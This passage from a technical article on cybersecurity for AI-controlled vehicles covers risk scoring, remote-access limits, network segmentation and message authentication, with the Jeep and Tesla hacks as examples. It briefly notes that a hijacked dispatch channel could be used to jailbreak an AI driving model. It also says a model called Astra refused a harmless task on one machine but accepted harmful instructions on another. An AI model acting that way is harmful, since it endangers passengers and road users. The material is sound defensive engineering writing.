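Fortune (2015) reported that Miller and Valasek had spent the past year on the work. The US government advisory *Harman-Kardon Uconnect Vulnerability* (ICS-CERT, 2015) records that they coordinated with the company for nearly nine months before going public. Knowledge scores zero in both columns because the pair worked from a car that anyone could buy. Breier and Hou recommend scoring it this way unless an attacker needs controlled information that a purchased unit would not reveal. The window is "easy"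 rather than "unlimited" because the attacker needed access to Sprint's network. The equipment scores assume that finding the flaw required tools to extract and study the control units' software, and that repeating the attack required little more than a computer and a phone.

Other analysts would score it differently. FCA US's *Unhacking the hack* (2015) says only that the work took the two experts "months". If that meant six months or less (17), and the pair counted as one expert (6) with ordinary equipment, the first total would be 24 and the feasibility low. For the repetition, ICS-CERT considered a working attack difficult to build, partly because Sprint had by then blocked the route. Allowing a month of an expert's time would bring the total to 11, which still makes the feasibility high. Adding specialised equipment would bring it to 15 and make the feasibility medium. Even with the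 scores that bring the two columns closest together, publication raises the risk value from 3 to 4 without any change to the car.

Fiat Chrysler's description of its own flaw fits only the left column. Costa-Roberts (2015), in *Fiat Chrysler announces recall after hackers gain control of moving car*, quotes the company's statement that the hack had required "unique and extensive technical knowledge" and long periods of writing code. That fairly describes the effort of finding the flaw, but not what a second attacker would need. The company also objected to the researchers releasing "how-to information", which makes sense only if publication makes the attack easier.

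The situation in the right column never fully occurred, because Sprint blocked the cellular route before the researchers released the details in early August. If Sprint had been unable to filter the traffic, people could have used those details to reach unpatched Jeeps for months, since many owners were slow to install the update.

### How long a rating lasts

A feasibility rating describes the effort an attack would take on the day of the rating, and that effort can fall later. Breier and Hou rate a hardware attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a control unit accept unauthorised software. For the first attacker, the attack scores 27, which means very low feasibility. For someone who follows a published procedure and has unlimited access to the unit, it scores 11, which means high feasibility. Smart card evaluators rate the discovery of an attack separately from its later use,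 but ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction.

Breier and Hou recommend rating for the follower from the start, unless evidence shows that every new unit would take the full effort again. They argue that vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, long enough for procedures and shared secrets to spread. They wrote the rule for hardware attacks, but the argument is at least as strong for remote ones, which a follower can repeat without travelling to the car. Under this rule, a design team would have given the Jeep's path a 5 before anyone had attacked it. However, many remote paths will then rate high, which makes the rating less useful for deciding what to fix first. A team can lower the rating only with evidence such as a test report, not with a supplier's description of its protections.

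A fix only partly restores the original rating, so the new rating belongs somewhere between the two columns. After the Jeep's update, an attacker needed a new way into the radio, but the published work on what lay beyond the radio was still available, so a newcomer would not have had to repeat the whole year of work.

Breier and Hou would reopen a rating when the architecture or the range of likely attackers changes, when the team finds another secret or security decision that needs protecting, or when someone publishes an attack on the same family of components. With an AI controller, a new model version, or a new tool or data source that the model can use, also changes the item and is a reason to reopen the rating. Grimm likewise argues that manufacturers have to keep updating risk assessments after a car is on the road, and found gaps in how ISO/SAE 21434 covers that period.

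### Are the scores too subjective?

Engineers who use the standard have complained about its scoring almost from the beginning. Within months of the standard's publication, Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022) described trouble getting realistic and consistent feasibility ratings in *A supplier’s perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*. According to Breier and Hou, they singled out the window of opportunity as a factor that analysts understand very differently. *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which applied a TARA to car cameras, left out elapsed time because the factor didn't suit attacks on hardware. Leaving it out of the Jeep example would remove 19 of the 32 points.

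The choice of method can matter as much as the choice of level. HEAVENS 2.0, a TARA method that Grimm uses, has no elapsed-time factor. It gives each of the other four factors up to 3 points, with more points for an easier attack, and divides the total by the maximum of 12. The first Jeep research would score about 0.58, which is low rather than very low. With severe impact, the HEAVENS matrix turns that into a risk value of 4. The repetition scores 0.83, which gives a risk value of 5. A company using HEAVENS would probably have acted on the original flaw, while one using the standard's example values might only have recorded a claim.

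Even the standard's simplest method leaves room for judgement. ICS-CERT classed the Jeep flaw as exploitable from an adjacent network, which would mean medium feasibility. But Sprint's network covered the whole country, so another analyst could reasonably have called it an ordinary network attack and rated its feasibility high.

The critics still want to keep scoring. Greiner and colleagues propose more specific interpretations of the standard and more examples for its annex. Automation may also reduce the variation between analysts. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes a system that scores the five factors separately for each attack method, because rating a whole attack tree at once is often unreliable. Both remedies aim mainly at consistency, but analysts can agree on a wrong score. The scores are most useful as a record of assumptions.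 A later reviewer can learn little from "risk value 2", but can check the claim that an attack takes "more than six months of work by several experts" and remove it after a publication like the Jeep paper.

### The link to functional safety

*Functional safety* is the branch of engineering that deals with harm from faults, such as a sensor that fails or a processor that miscalculates. TARA already draws on its road-vehicle standard, ISO 26262, which supplies the criteria for rating safety impact in the worked example in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026). Safety and security teams can therefore at least describe an injury in the same terms. Critics want the standards aligned more closely, a call that *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (2025) traces back to 2013.

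The weak point is the assumption that separate parts fail independently. A safety engineer may reasonably expect two parts to rarely fail at the same moment, but an attacker can make this happen, as Miller and Valasek did in 2016 when they silenced the unit sending genuine commands and sent false ones in its place. Breier and Hou cite tests in which deliberately induced faults affected even processors certified to the highest automotive safety level, which run two cores that check each other. Grimm calls the joint treatment of failures and attacks underexplored, and particularly important for highly automated vehicles. The independence problem is probably the most serious of the criticisms for AI-run machines, because a driverless car relies on its backup systems in situations where an ordinary car would also have a driver. For each backup, a team should ask whether an attacker who defeats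 the main system could reach the backup by the same path.

### When AI supplies the expertise

Expertise can account for up to 8 points, on the assumption that experts are scarce. AI tools may be changing that. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026, *Cybersecurity AI*) used an AI agent with human operators to help find 38 vulnerabilities in three consumer robots in about seven hours. They estimate that experts working in the traditional way would have needed 33 hours. They rated 30 of the 38 vulnerabilities as high or critical in severity.

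The lead authors work for Alias Robotics, which sells robot security and develops the agent. The times are approximate and do not come from a controlled comparison. Human operators guided the work, and an outside team that examined one of the robots without the agent got similar results in about five hours. Many of the flaws were basic, such as missing authentication. The study does not show that a layman with an AI tool could have carried out the Jeep research.

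The reported time saving, from 33 hours to seven, lowers the attack-potential score by only 1 point, because work that fits within a week scores 1 and seven hours scores 0. Reducing the required expertise from expert to layman would have a larger effect. It would remove 6 points, which could turn any medium rating into a high one, but the study did not test laymen. If AI tools also cut a six-month project to a month, the elapsed-time score would fall by another 13 points. Together, the two changes would take an attack path from 32 points to 13, or from very low feasibility to high.

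The standard's scale can account for this, since analysts rate expertise and time by what is possible at the time of the rating. Manufacturers can also use the same tools to look for flaws before release. But neither updates existing ratings. An attack judged in 2022 to need several experts may no longer need them, even if nobody has published anything about the component.

### What an analysis can leave out

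The choice of what to score matters more than the scores. An AI developer might naturally draw the boundary of the item around the model, with prompts and images going in and commands coming out. The team could then carefully list jailbreaks and misleading road signs, reduce the risk of each to an acceptable value, and never consider the CAN bus. The model would issue the correct command in every test, but the analysis would miss all four published car hacks, because they took place outside that boundary.

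An analysis can just as easily leave out the cloud, since the car and its servers often belong to different teams. The attack on the Jeep went through Sprint's network, and the quickest fix was made there too, so an analysis that stopped at the car's antenna would have missed both. If an AI controller runs on a remote server, its commands start at that server. The standard's example matrix also doesn't account for how many vehicles an attack can reach. A severe, easily exploited flaw gets a 5 whether it is in one car or in a server that commands a hundred thousand. Breier and Hou ask separately whether a successful attack on one unit helps with attacks on others, and they demand stronger evidence if it does. Teams that analyse fleets need to ask a similar question.

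The analysts should also list the controller among the places where an attack path can begin. Message authentication codes confirm that a steering request came from the controller, so they would pass a harmful request from a controller that an attacker had tricked or taken over. A team that trusts the controller and protects only what lies below it could mistake these codes for a complete defence against false steering requests. The analysts can apply Breier and Hou's rule about evidence here too, and give no credit for the model's alignment until tests on the actual machine support it. Tests on a different machine are not enough because a model can refuse a harmless task on one machine and accept harmful instructions on another, as Astra did with the Corolla and the robot arm.

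## Restricting remote access and separating networks

Engineers can reduce the number of remote attack paths by letting fewer people and servers command the machine remotely and by segmenting its network. Both measures work regardless of which AI model controls the machine.

### Who may command the machine from a distance

A driverless car usually accepts commands from several parties besides its onboard controller. The limits in the last column are judgements, and some fleets will need different ones.

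| Party | What it needs to do | What it should not be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Read fault data and diagnose problems | Switch off a car in traffic |
| Fleet operator | Set destinations, recall a car, ask it to pull over | Send steering or brake requests |
| Owner's app | Lock, unlock or start a parked car | Change anything while the car is moving |
| Remote driver | Help a car that is stuck | Drive at speed, or without live video |
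| Update server | Deliver new software | Install it while the car is moving |

The update server sends no driving commands, but it has the broadest power of the five because new software can change how the car handles every other command. A car can check that a signed update is genuine, but someone still has to decide who may order an installation and when.

The remote driver's access is the hardest to restrict, because the job may involve steering. In one design, the driver's wheel and pedal movements travel over the mobile network and replace the controller's commands. In another, the driver only suggests a path, and the controller decides whether to follow it. The second design is safer if someone steals the driver's account, since a well-aligned controller can refuse to drive into a wall. It may still follow a harmful suggestion that looks reasonable, because it can't tell who is using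 the account.

Remote access also tends to outlast the reason for granting it. Nordqvist (2026), in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*, suggests that fleet operators ask what happens to access when a driver leaves, a vehicle changes hands or a supplier's contract ends. If a former supplier's login still works, an attacker could use it, and testing the car will not reveal the problem.

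None of these parties should rely on the mobile network to keep attackers out. In *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars*, Bitsikas, Veara and Ranganathan (2025) studied the mobile connections of a Tesla Model 3 and a Cybertruck from the outside. They found that a false base station could hijack the connection and that insecure fallback modes could quietly degrade the service. They argue that ISO/SAE 21434 and the UN's vehicle regulations assume a more secure link than these cars have. These weaknesses don't directly threaten the steering, but they do threaten the owner's privacy and the connection, which a remote driver needs to control the car.

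### When a stolen account is enough

In early 2026 the security researchers Shubham Shah and Sam Curry took over a customer account at a car brand, then used it to unlock a test car and start its engine. According to *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* (Mascellino, 2026), they got in through an administrator's console that still had its default password, on login servers that two brands used. Control of the servers let them change the account's login details, sign in through the ordinary app and send commands while the owner stood by. The account also showed the car's location. Both carmakers, which asked the researchers not to name them, fixed the problem about two hours after hearing of it.

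The manufacturer's server sent the command to the car by the usual route, in the name of a customer whose login it had accepted, so a message authentication code on the command would have been valid. The attacker did not break into the car or need a flaw in its software. The boundary that failed was in the cloud, between the public login service and the administrator's controls behind it.

One such failure can expose many cars. The researchers wrote that they could have opened a session for any customer account on the affected servers, though they sent commands only to cars they owned or had permission to use. The Hacker News' *Default 'admin:admin' Server Password Helps Researchers Hack Two Automakers* (2026) notes that they tested the complete attack only on American accounts and vehicles. In July, Shah found a separate route through one carmaker's Australian systems that also allowed remote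 unlocking. He doesn't say whether the company has fixed it. Neither write-up reports malicious use or says whether the researchers looked for it.

The physical effects were limited to what the app could do. Someone who steals a customer's account can't steer the car, because the app has no steering command. A dispatcher's account at a driverless taxi company could be much more dangerous, depending on what the company lets dispatchers do. If one account can halt every car at once, whoever steals it can block a city's roads without compromising a brake controller.

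A company can reduce this danger both on the server and in the car. It can set the server to require a second employee's approval for any order that affects more than a few cars, and to cap the number of cars that any account can command in an hour. The car's own software can refuse a remote engine start unless the car is parked, whichever account sent the request. The limit in the car matters more, because an intruder who controls the server can probably switch off checks that run there.

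Warnings to the owner also need protection. The researchers' changes left the owner's app logged in, so nothing looked wrong, and they could divert its notifications away from the owner's phone. A notice on the car's screen that someone has changed the login details would be harder to suppress, provided the car doesn't depend on the same server to display it.

A gateway in the car can't protect data held in the cloud. *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot* (gHale, 2026) describes a cloud service that left data from about 800,000 Volkswagen Group electric cars openly accessible for months. The data included precise locations and owners' contact details. Nordqvist says account security and controls inside the vehicle address different parts of the problem.

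### Where researchers find the flaws

Basu and colleagues' analysis of 413 automotive vulnerabilities, published in *Software Quality Journal* in September 2026, gives some idea of how common weaknesses outside the car are. The team took records from the US National Vulnerability Database and cross-checked them against other security sources. According to Öz, external applications accounted for 36.2% of the flaws (about 150), chip systems and embedded software for 23.5%, and telematics (the units that record and transmit data about the car) for 14.8%.

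The share of flaws in apps, websites and cloud services was nearly three times as high in these records as in earlier work covering 2010 to 2019. About 45% of the 413 records had a high severity rating. The researchers also scanned 20 open-source projects used in automotive software and found 827 vulnerable libraries, which are ready-made code that many products can share.

*Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) uses a different breakdown of flaws. It places 297 inside the vehicle, or 45.8%, which implies a total of roughly 650. Entertainment units account for 70% of those 297, or nearly a third of all the flaws in the study. Cloud platforms stand out among the systems outside the vehicle.

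The two studies' results can't be combined because they use different categories, but both studies found many flaws in systems that don't control driving. These findings strengthen the case for separating such systems from the ones that do. They are weaker evidence that cars have become easier to control remotely. Researchers can test some websites and apps without buying a car, so part of the shift may be due to where they looked.

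### Oslo's test of two electric buses

Sometimes operators worry about the manufacturer. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport operator, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL at an isolated site inside a mountain. EMTA's *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (2025) reports Ruter's finding that the cameras had no internet connection and so could not send images out.

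Ruter's tests found that the Yutong bus could receive software updates over the air, while the VDL bus could not. Yutong had direct access to its bus for updates and diagnostics. Sustainable Bus' *Ruter identifies cybersecurity risks in connected electric buses during tests* reports that this access could in theory allow someone to stop the bus or make it unusable. Fortune (2025) wrote more bluntly that the test showed the manufacturer could remotely turn the buses off. Ruter's "in theory" matters because the access does not show that anyone has used it to stop a bus.

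Yutong rejected the allegation. In Sustainable Bus's *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says it updates buses only with the operator's explicit approval and that the updates cover comfort, interface and diagnostic functions, not vehicle control. It also says that local operators, not Yutong, manage remote features such as warming the cabin.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Ruter described what the access might permit and Yutong described how it uses that access. An operator should therefore ask where the approval takes effect. If someone has to press a button on the bus before an update can install, an intruder on Yutong's servers can't skip that step, but the intruder might be able to forge an approval that is only a record on the server. Ruter's tests also led to reports of vulnerabilities in the update platform, which have since been fixed,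 so the danger did not depend only on the manufacturer's intentions.

The bus's critical systems were not closely integrated, which made it possible to cut the bus off from outside contact and inspect updates before they took effect. A more integrated vehicle might not keep running properly if it were cut off.

An operator could remove the SIM card that connects a bus to the mobile network. This would take away the ability to stop many buses at once from another country, which was the authorities' main concern. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) argue in *ITS Norway mener* that one SIM card more or less doesn't solve the security problem. This is a reasonable objection, since a bus without a connection still needs software, and a technician's laptop can carry bad software too.

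In August 2026 Norway's transport ministry proposed security guidance for public buyers of buses and an exemption from the zero-emission requirement where security demands it, according to Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026). The minister wanted Norway to avoid depending too much on one supplier or one country. *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* (Hemmer-Hansen, 2026) reports that Denmark's largest transit company, Movia, also plans to tighten security. Buying from more countries limits how many buses any one company can stop, but buyers also need technical limits on remote access because each company can still do just as much to the buses it supplied.

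### Dividing the network step by step

Engineers segment networks on the assumption that an attacker will get in somewhere. NHTSA's voluntary *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) recommends isolating units with wireless connections from those that control braking, steering and propulsion, and using gateways that pass only messages on an approved list between networks. Nordqvist describes the agency's broader approach as layered protection, in which prevention, detection and recovery back each other up.

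To separate the networks, engineers first group the machine's components by how much harm a false message to each one could do. The steering and brakes belong in one segment and the entertainment unit in another, even if sharing a wire would be cheaper. Engineers also have to look for units connected to both segments, like those that let attackers cross between the 2011 sedan's CAN buses.

**A gateway with an allow-list.** The segments still have to exchange some information, so a gateway joins them. It passes only the messages on an *allow-list*. A list of forbidden messages is less safe because it can only cover attacks that someone has thought of. The gateway can also check that values are within their expected range, that messages aren't arriving too often and that the car is in a suitable state.

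Separating networks with a gateway partly makes up for the lack of sender authentication on a CAN bus. The gateway can identify which bus a message arrived on, even though it can't identify which unit sent it. If a brake request arrives on the entertainment bus, the gateway can drop it without any cryptography. It can't block a false request from another unit on the brake bus, because that message never passes through the gateway.

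**Restricted diagnostics.** Mechanics need some commands that would be dangerous on the road, such as those that stop a control unit from transmitting, replace its software or move an actuator to test it. NHTSA advises manufacturers to limit diagnostic functions to the operating mode they are meant for. A car can, for example, let any tool read fault codes but accept the more powerful commands only when it is parked and has verified that the tool is authorised. Independent garages need a fair way to obtain that authorisation, or the restriction will also lock out legitimate mechanics.

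**One-way links.** Some information needs to travel in only one direction. For example, the screen has to show the car's speed but doesn't need to send anything back to the brakes. A hardware one-way link has a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so an intruder can't reverse it by changing software. An ordinary CAN connection set to "listen only" gives less protection if the intruder can change the setting.

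A one-way link can't carry a request to resend a lost message or a confirmation that a message arrived. This is tolerable for a speed display that refreshes many times a second. A one-way link also suits a log of the controller's commands, because someone who later takes over the controller can add false entries but can't erase the old ones. Steering commands need feedback, so a one-way link can't be the controller's only connection to the steering.

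### An allow-list for an AI driving computer

Suppose a driverless car has five network segments: the connected units (the mobile link and entertainment system), the AI driving computer, the driving controls, the body controls (locks, lights and wipers) and the diagnostic port. Cameras connect directly to the driving computer. With *n* segments, there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible one-way crossings, so this car has 20. The list below allows eight of them.

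| From | To | Allowed | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected units | Driving computer | Destination; request to pull over; update files | Fixed format and limited rate; updates install only when parked |
| Driving computer | Connected units | Position, status and route | None |
| Driving computer | Driving controls | Steering, brake and speed requests | Automated driving is on; normal range and rate |
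| Driving controls | Driving computer | Measured steering angle, speed and faults | None |
| Driving computer | Body controls | Indicators, lights and wipers | None |
| Connected units | Body controls | Lock and unlock | Car is parked |
| Diagnostic port | Driving controls | Requests for fault codes; tests and new software | Tests and software only when parked, from an authorised tool |
| Driving controls | Diagnostic port | Replies to those requests | None |

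If an attacker takes over the entertainment system and sends a brake request, the gateway drops it, because its rules allow no messages from the connected units to the driving controls. The attacker can still send a false destination, and the car would then drive normally to the wrong place. This might frighten or strand a passenger, but it is far less dangerous than sudden braking on a motorway.

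An attacker could also reach the steering indirectly, because the connected units can send messages to the driving computer, which can send steering requests. A flaw in the code that reads destinations could give the attacker control of the driving computer, and with it permission to steer. The gateway would pass the false requests just as it passes genuine ones, so the crossing from the connected units to the driving computer needs the most careful testing of the eight.

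The gateway can check outside messages more thoroughly when they have a fixed format. If a destination arrives as coordinates, for example, the gateway can easily check that it is inside the service area. If the operator's instructions reach an AI model as free text, the gateway can check their length and frequency but not their meaning, so someone who had taken over the dispatch server could use this permitted channel to try to jailbreak the model. Fixed formats remove most of that opportunity, but they also make it harder for a legitimate dispatcher to pass on details, such as that the passenger is waiting at the back entrance.

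The "parked" condition in the table also depends on the gateway having an accurate speed reading. An attacker who can falsify that reading could make a moving car seem parked. The gateway should take the speed directly from the driving controls and treat a missing reading as a sign that the car might be moving.

### Central, domain and zonal layouts

Where the gateway sits depends on how the manufacturer arranges the car's computers. Three layouts are common, and many cars mix them.

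| Layout | Arrangement | Cost | What one compromised unit exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central gateway | Several networks meet at one gateway | Low for an existing design, which keeps most of its control units | The gateway exposes every network it joins |
| Domain | One strong computer manages each group of functions, such as driving or entertainment | Several powerful computers and long wiring, because one function's parts may be all over the car | A domain computer exposes its own functions, and others only if the links between domains are weak |
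| Zonal | A controller in each area of the car connects everything nearby to one or more central computers | Less wiring and weight, but a nearly complete redesign | A zone controller exposes a mixture of nearby parts; a central computer may expose almost every function |

A central gateway is the easiest of the three to add to an older design and gives engineers only one list to maintain, but it is a single point of failure. *ACTISM* (2024), which models threats to automotive systems, includes a case in which an attacker floods the central gateway with invalid data until it crashes or stops. If every steering request passes through that gateway, the flood blocks the AI controller's commands without altering any of them. A direct link between the driving computer and the steering avoids this, but then no gateway checks the requests.

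The domain layout fits the allow-list above most naturally because it already groups the components that need protecting together. In a zonal car, the same controller might serve a door lock, a headlight and a brake because they are near each other. Designers then have to separate their traffic with software rules instead of separate wires, and a configuration mistake can undo the separation without any visible change to the car.

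A zonal car may also run the AI driving software and the entertainment system on one central computer, with software partitions between them. This saves money and lets the two share processing power, but a flaw in the partitioning could let an attacker reach the controller without crossing any gateway. Of these options, a domain layout is probably the easiest to defend for an AI-run car. A zonal layout can be nearly as easy to defend if the steering and brakes keep their own wiring and a separate computer.

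### When an attacker reprograms the gateway

A gateway protects the driving controls only while it runs the software its designers intended. In 2016, researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab operated the brakes of a moving Tesla Model S from 12 miles (19 kilometres) away. They entered through the car's web browser and reached the driving networks by replacing the gateway's software. Tesla sent owners an update within ten days and added a check that new software for its control units was genuine.

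The Tesla had a gateway separating its networks, which the recalled Jeep needed, but the attack still reached the brakes because the gateway accepted new software from the connected side, which it was supposed to guard against. A safer gateway rejects changes from that side unless it can verify them itself. It also checks changes to its allow-list as strictly as changes to its code, because adding one row to the list can help an attacker as much as replacing the whole program.

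Attackers may also find an easier way into the connected side than a browser. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026) describes a scenario in which the victim installs an app with a hidden backdoor from the car's own app store. An attacker who controlled the entertainment unit could then cross a vulnerable gateway and send commands to the brakes or steering. The paper does not demonstrate this attack on a car, but the first step, compromising the entertainment unit, is no longer far-fetched. In August 2026, ThaiCERT's *Malware Hijacks Android Car Head Units* (2026) reported that the security company Kaspersky had found malware that reached entertainment units through their update mechanism. Criminals used it for advertising fraud and to relay internet traffic, not to control vehicles, so they already have a financial reason to break into these units.

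### Features that need a way through

Separation also weakens when a useful feature has to send messages between the networks, and the risk depends heavily on what designers let those messages contain. Pentz gives the example of parking assistance. If the screen sends steering angles, an attacker who controls the screen can steer the car. If it sends only "park in the space on the left", a computer on the driving side can work out the angles, check for obstacles and refuse the request when the car is moving faster than walking pace. The attacker could then start an unwanted parking manoeuvre but could not choose how the wheels turn.

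Such crossings tend to accumulate. A manufacturer may sell a car with a short allow-list and later add an app that moves the car out of a garage, then a subscription that changes how it accelerates. Each feature may be reasonable alone, but together they can restore the connection that the original design avoided. Before approving a new row on the allow-list, an engineer should therefore trace every route it completes, including routes through the driving computer.

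The 2026 demonstration on a BYD Shark 6 for Australian television shows how hard it is to judge network separation from a list of a hack's effects. Carscoops' *A Hacker Took Control Of A BYD For TV* reports that security specialist Dan Hreszczuk locked the driver in, played loud music, and operated the wipers and lights while the pickup was moving. He also listened through its microphones. The article presents this as an easy hack through passwordless access, whereas Fortify Labs described simulated manufacturer access.

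The article mentions no effect on the steering or brakes, and it doesn't say whether Hreszczuk tried to control them. The Shark's driving controls may be well separated, or the demonstration may not have tested them. A useful test report would list the commands that the gateway blocked as well as those that worked.

Even when they don't involve steering or brakes, these effects could be serious in a driverless car. A human driver who loses the headlights notices immediately and can slow down. An AI controller that depends on cameras may lose much of its view of the road and may not recognize that a failed light is the cause. Designers who classify lights and wipers as comfort features because a human driver could briefly manage without them should reconsider when cameras replace the driver. The allow-list above lets only the driving computer operate the lights and wipers, so an intruder in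 the entertainment system can't turn off the headlights.

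## Authenticating commands and software

A gateway can't block a false request that starts on the brake bus, so the brake unit has to reject it. The unit must check within milliseconds who sent each request, whether anyone changed it and whether it is recent.

### How a control unit checks a command

AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that writes common standards for vehicle software, publishes a widely used method called Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC). The sender and receiver share a secret key, and AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024) defines how each uses it.

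Suppose the driving computer requests 18 degrees of steering. It runs an algorithm, usually AES-CMAC, on the request, a label for the message type, the secret key and a *freshness value*, usually a counter that rises by one after each message. The result is a 128-bit message authentication code, or tag. The computer sends the request with the last few bits of the counter and the first part of the tag.

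The steering unit keeps its own count and uses the bits it receives to work out the full counter value. It then calculates the tag with its own copy of the key and accepts the request only if the two tags match. If someone changes the angle in transit, the tags no longer match, and nobody without the key can calculate the correct tag. A replayed message fails because the counter has since increased.

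A counter gives less protection against delay, because it shows the order of messages but not their age. An attacker who controlled a gateway could hold each request for half a second and then pass it on, in order and with a valid tag. AUTOSAR also allows a timestamp as the freshness value, which would expose the delay if the two units' clocks agreed.

Authentication tags don't help if a command never arrives. *SoK: Kicking CAN Down the Road* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 150 papers on CAN security. Of the 107 that contributed defences, 88 mainly protected message integrity and only 5 mainly protected availability.

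### Why the tags are short

A classic CAN message carries at most 64 bits of data, half the length of a full tag. AUTOSAR therefore lets manufacturers shorten tags, and defines three standard profiles:

| Profile | Tag | Counter bits sent | Bits left for the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 bits | 8 | 32 |
| 2 | 24 bits | None | 40 |
| 3 | 28 bits | 4 | 32 |

Profile 2 has no freshness value, so the receiver would accept a replayed message. AUTOSAR restricts it to cases where the units have no synchronised counter. If the sender transmits only four bits of the counter, the receiver can miss up to 15 messages in a row and still be sure of the full count. At 100 messages a second, an interruption of about 0.15 seconds reaches that limit, so the units also need a way to resynchronise.

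Shorter tags are easier to guess. A tag of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so an attacker making *r* guesses a second needs 2ⁿ/*r* seconds to try them all. At 100 guesses a second, that takes 47 hours for a 24-bit tag, 31 days for a 28-bit tag and nearly six billion years for a 64-bit tag. AUTOSAR notes that NIST considers 64 bits or more sufficient against guessing.

An attacker will often succeed sooner. If genuine messages keep advancing the counter, each guess is an independent attempt, and the chance of success reaches 50% after about 32 hours for 24 bits and 22 days for 28 bits.

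An attacker who guesses a tag correctly gets only one message accepted. A steering unit that receives new requests many times a second would follow the false request only until the next genuine one arrived. A single message can do much more harm if it is a one-off order, such as an instruction to enter update mode. These orders should have longer tags, which would add little traffic because the orders are rare.

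Guesses also add up across a fleet. An attacker who compromised a unit in each of 100,000 cars and made 100 guesses a second in each would match a 24-bit tag in one of them about every 1.7 seconds.

### Limiting failed attempts

Receivers therefore need to limit failed authentication attempts. If a steering unit allowed only ten wrong tags a minute, trying every 24-bit value would take more than three years, and trying every 28-bit value would take about 51 years.

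AUTOSAR's standard has a "verify attempts" setting that caps how many counter values the receiver tries for one message, so that a unit can catch up after missing a few messages. Despite its name, the setting doesn't limit how many forged messages an attacker can try. A high value slightly helps the attacker, since each extra counter value gives the same wrong tag another chance to match.

Designers have to add the real limit themselves and decide what happens when a unit reaches it. If the unit then ignores all requests, an attacker can disable the steering just by sending wrong tags. It is safer for the unit to raise an alarm, switch to a new key if one is ready, and hand over to a fallback that doesn't depend on the same messages.

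The standard also lets a manufacturer build in an override that accepts messages that fail the check. This may be useful during development, but anyone who can switch it on in a finished car can bypass the tags.

### Delay and bandwidth

According to *Security in Automotive Networks* (2017), control units can calculate tags quickly even with limited computing power. Serag and colleagues caution that the work can still burden a unit that has to do it for every message it sends and receives. In *Cumulative Message Authentication Codes for Resource-Constrained IoT Networks* (2020), researchers connected two prototype control units, built from hobbyist circuit boards, to the diagnostic port of a 2016 Toyota Corolla and allowed only 50 milliseconds to create, send and check the tag for a message. A car at 108 kilometres per hour travels 1.5 metres in that time.

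Tags also use bandwidth, which is scarce on a CAN bus. Profiles 1 and 3 use half of each message for the tag and counter bits. A command that needs more than the remaining 32 bits has to be split, or the tag has to go in a separate message. *CANTO* (2019) warns that sending a separate tag for every message doubles the load on the bus and adds delay. A full 128-bit tag would need two extra messages, tripling the number on the bus.

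*CANTO* encodes the authentication data in the timing of messages, which leaves the payload free. Other schemes send the authentication data later, but a steering unit then has to either wait for it or act on an unverified request. Newer versions of CAN carry longer messages with room for longer authentication tags, so a manufacturer designing a new car can avoid most of the shortage of space.

SecOC may also not protect commands all the way to the actuator. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication* (2024) does not cover LIN, a cheap, slow network that often connects small motors such as those for windows and mirrors. A command could therefore have a valid tag as far as the last control unit but travel from there to the motor without one.

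### Sharing, storing and replacing keys

When several units need to read the same CAN message, the simplest arrangement is to give them all the same key. But a key that can check a message's authentication tag can also create one, so, as Serag and colleagues point out, an attacker who compromises any unit with the group's key can impersonate every other member. A separate key for each pair of units prevents this, but the sender may have to send the same message several times with different tags. A third design gives each unit its own key and adds a central monitor that holds all the keys and destroys false messages while they are still on the bus.

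Digital signatures would also solve the problem, because the key that checks a signature can't create one. AUTOSAR permits them, but a receiver needs the whole signature. A common type is 512 bits long and would fill eight CAN messages, not counting the command. For steering, the practical choice is usually a tag made with a key that only the driving computer and the steering unit hold.

Protected hardware inside the control unit should store the key. The unit's software can use this hardware to create or check a tag but can't read the key, so an intruder can't copy the key to another device. The intruder can still use the hardware to tag false commands for as long as they control the software.

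Breier and Hou recount how researchers have recovered keys from components of production cars, including keyless-entry and immobiliser systems. If every car of a model has the same key, an attacker can extract it from a scrapyard part and use it against all of them. The main remedy is to give each vehicle a different key, which limits the damage to one car but doesn't make the key harder to extract. Breier and Hou also recommend hardened security modules, short-lived credentials and limits on how often a unit can use a key. They advise manufacturers to keep an inventory of where each secret is and whether other units share it.

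Giving each car its own key makes repairs harder, because a replacement steering unit has to receive that car's key before it will accept commands. Garages therefore need an authorised way to install the key. The server that issues the keys also becomes as valuable to an attacker as any key in a car.

Keys also need replacing during a car's life. AUTOSAR requires that the counter never run out while a key is in use, and a 32-bit counter would run out after 497 days of continuous use at 100 messages a second. Profile 3's 64-bit counter removes this limit in practice, but a manufacturer still needs to be able to replace a key that may have leaked. Serag and colleagues found that few CAN researchers have studied how to withdraw a key from a compromised unit.

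### Secure boot and signed updates

Tags protect a command only if the software that creates them is genuine. *Secure boot* checks this each time a control unit starts. A small program that nobody can change after manufacture checks the signature on the next piece of software and runs it only if the signature is valid. That software checks the next piece the same way, and so on until the whole unit is running.

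*Signed updates* apply the same check to new software. The manufacturer signs each update with a private key that never leaves its protected systems, and the car checks the signature with the matching public key. Tesla added this kind of check after the 2016 attack on its gateway. The car also needs to record the lowest version it will accept, because otherwise an attacker could install an old update with a valid signature and a known flaw.

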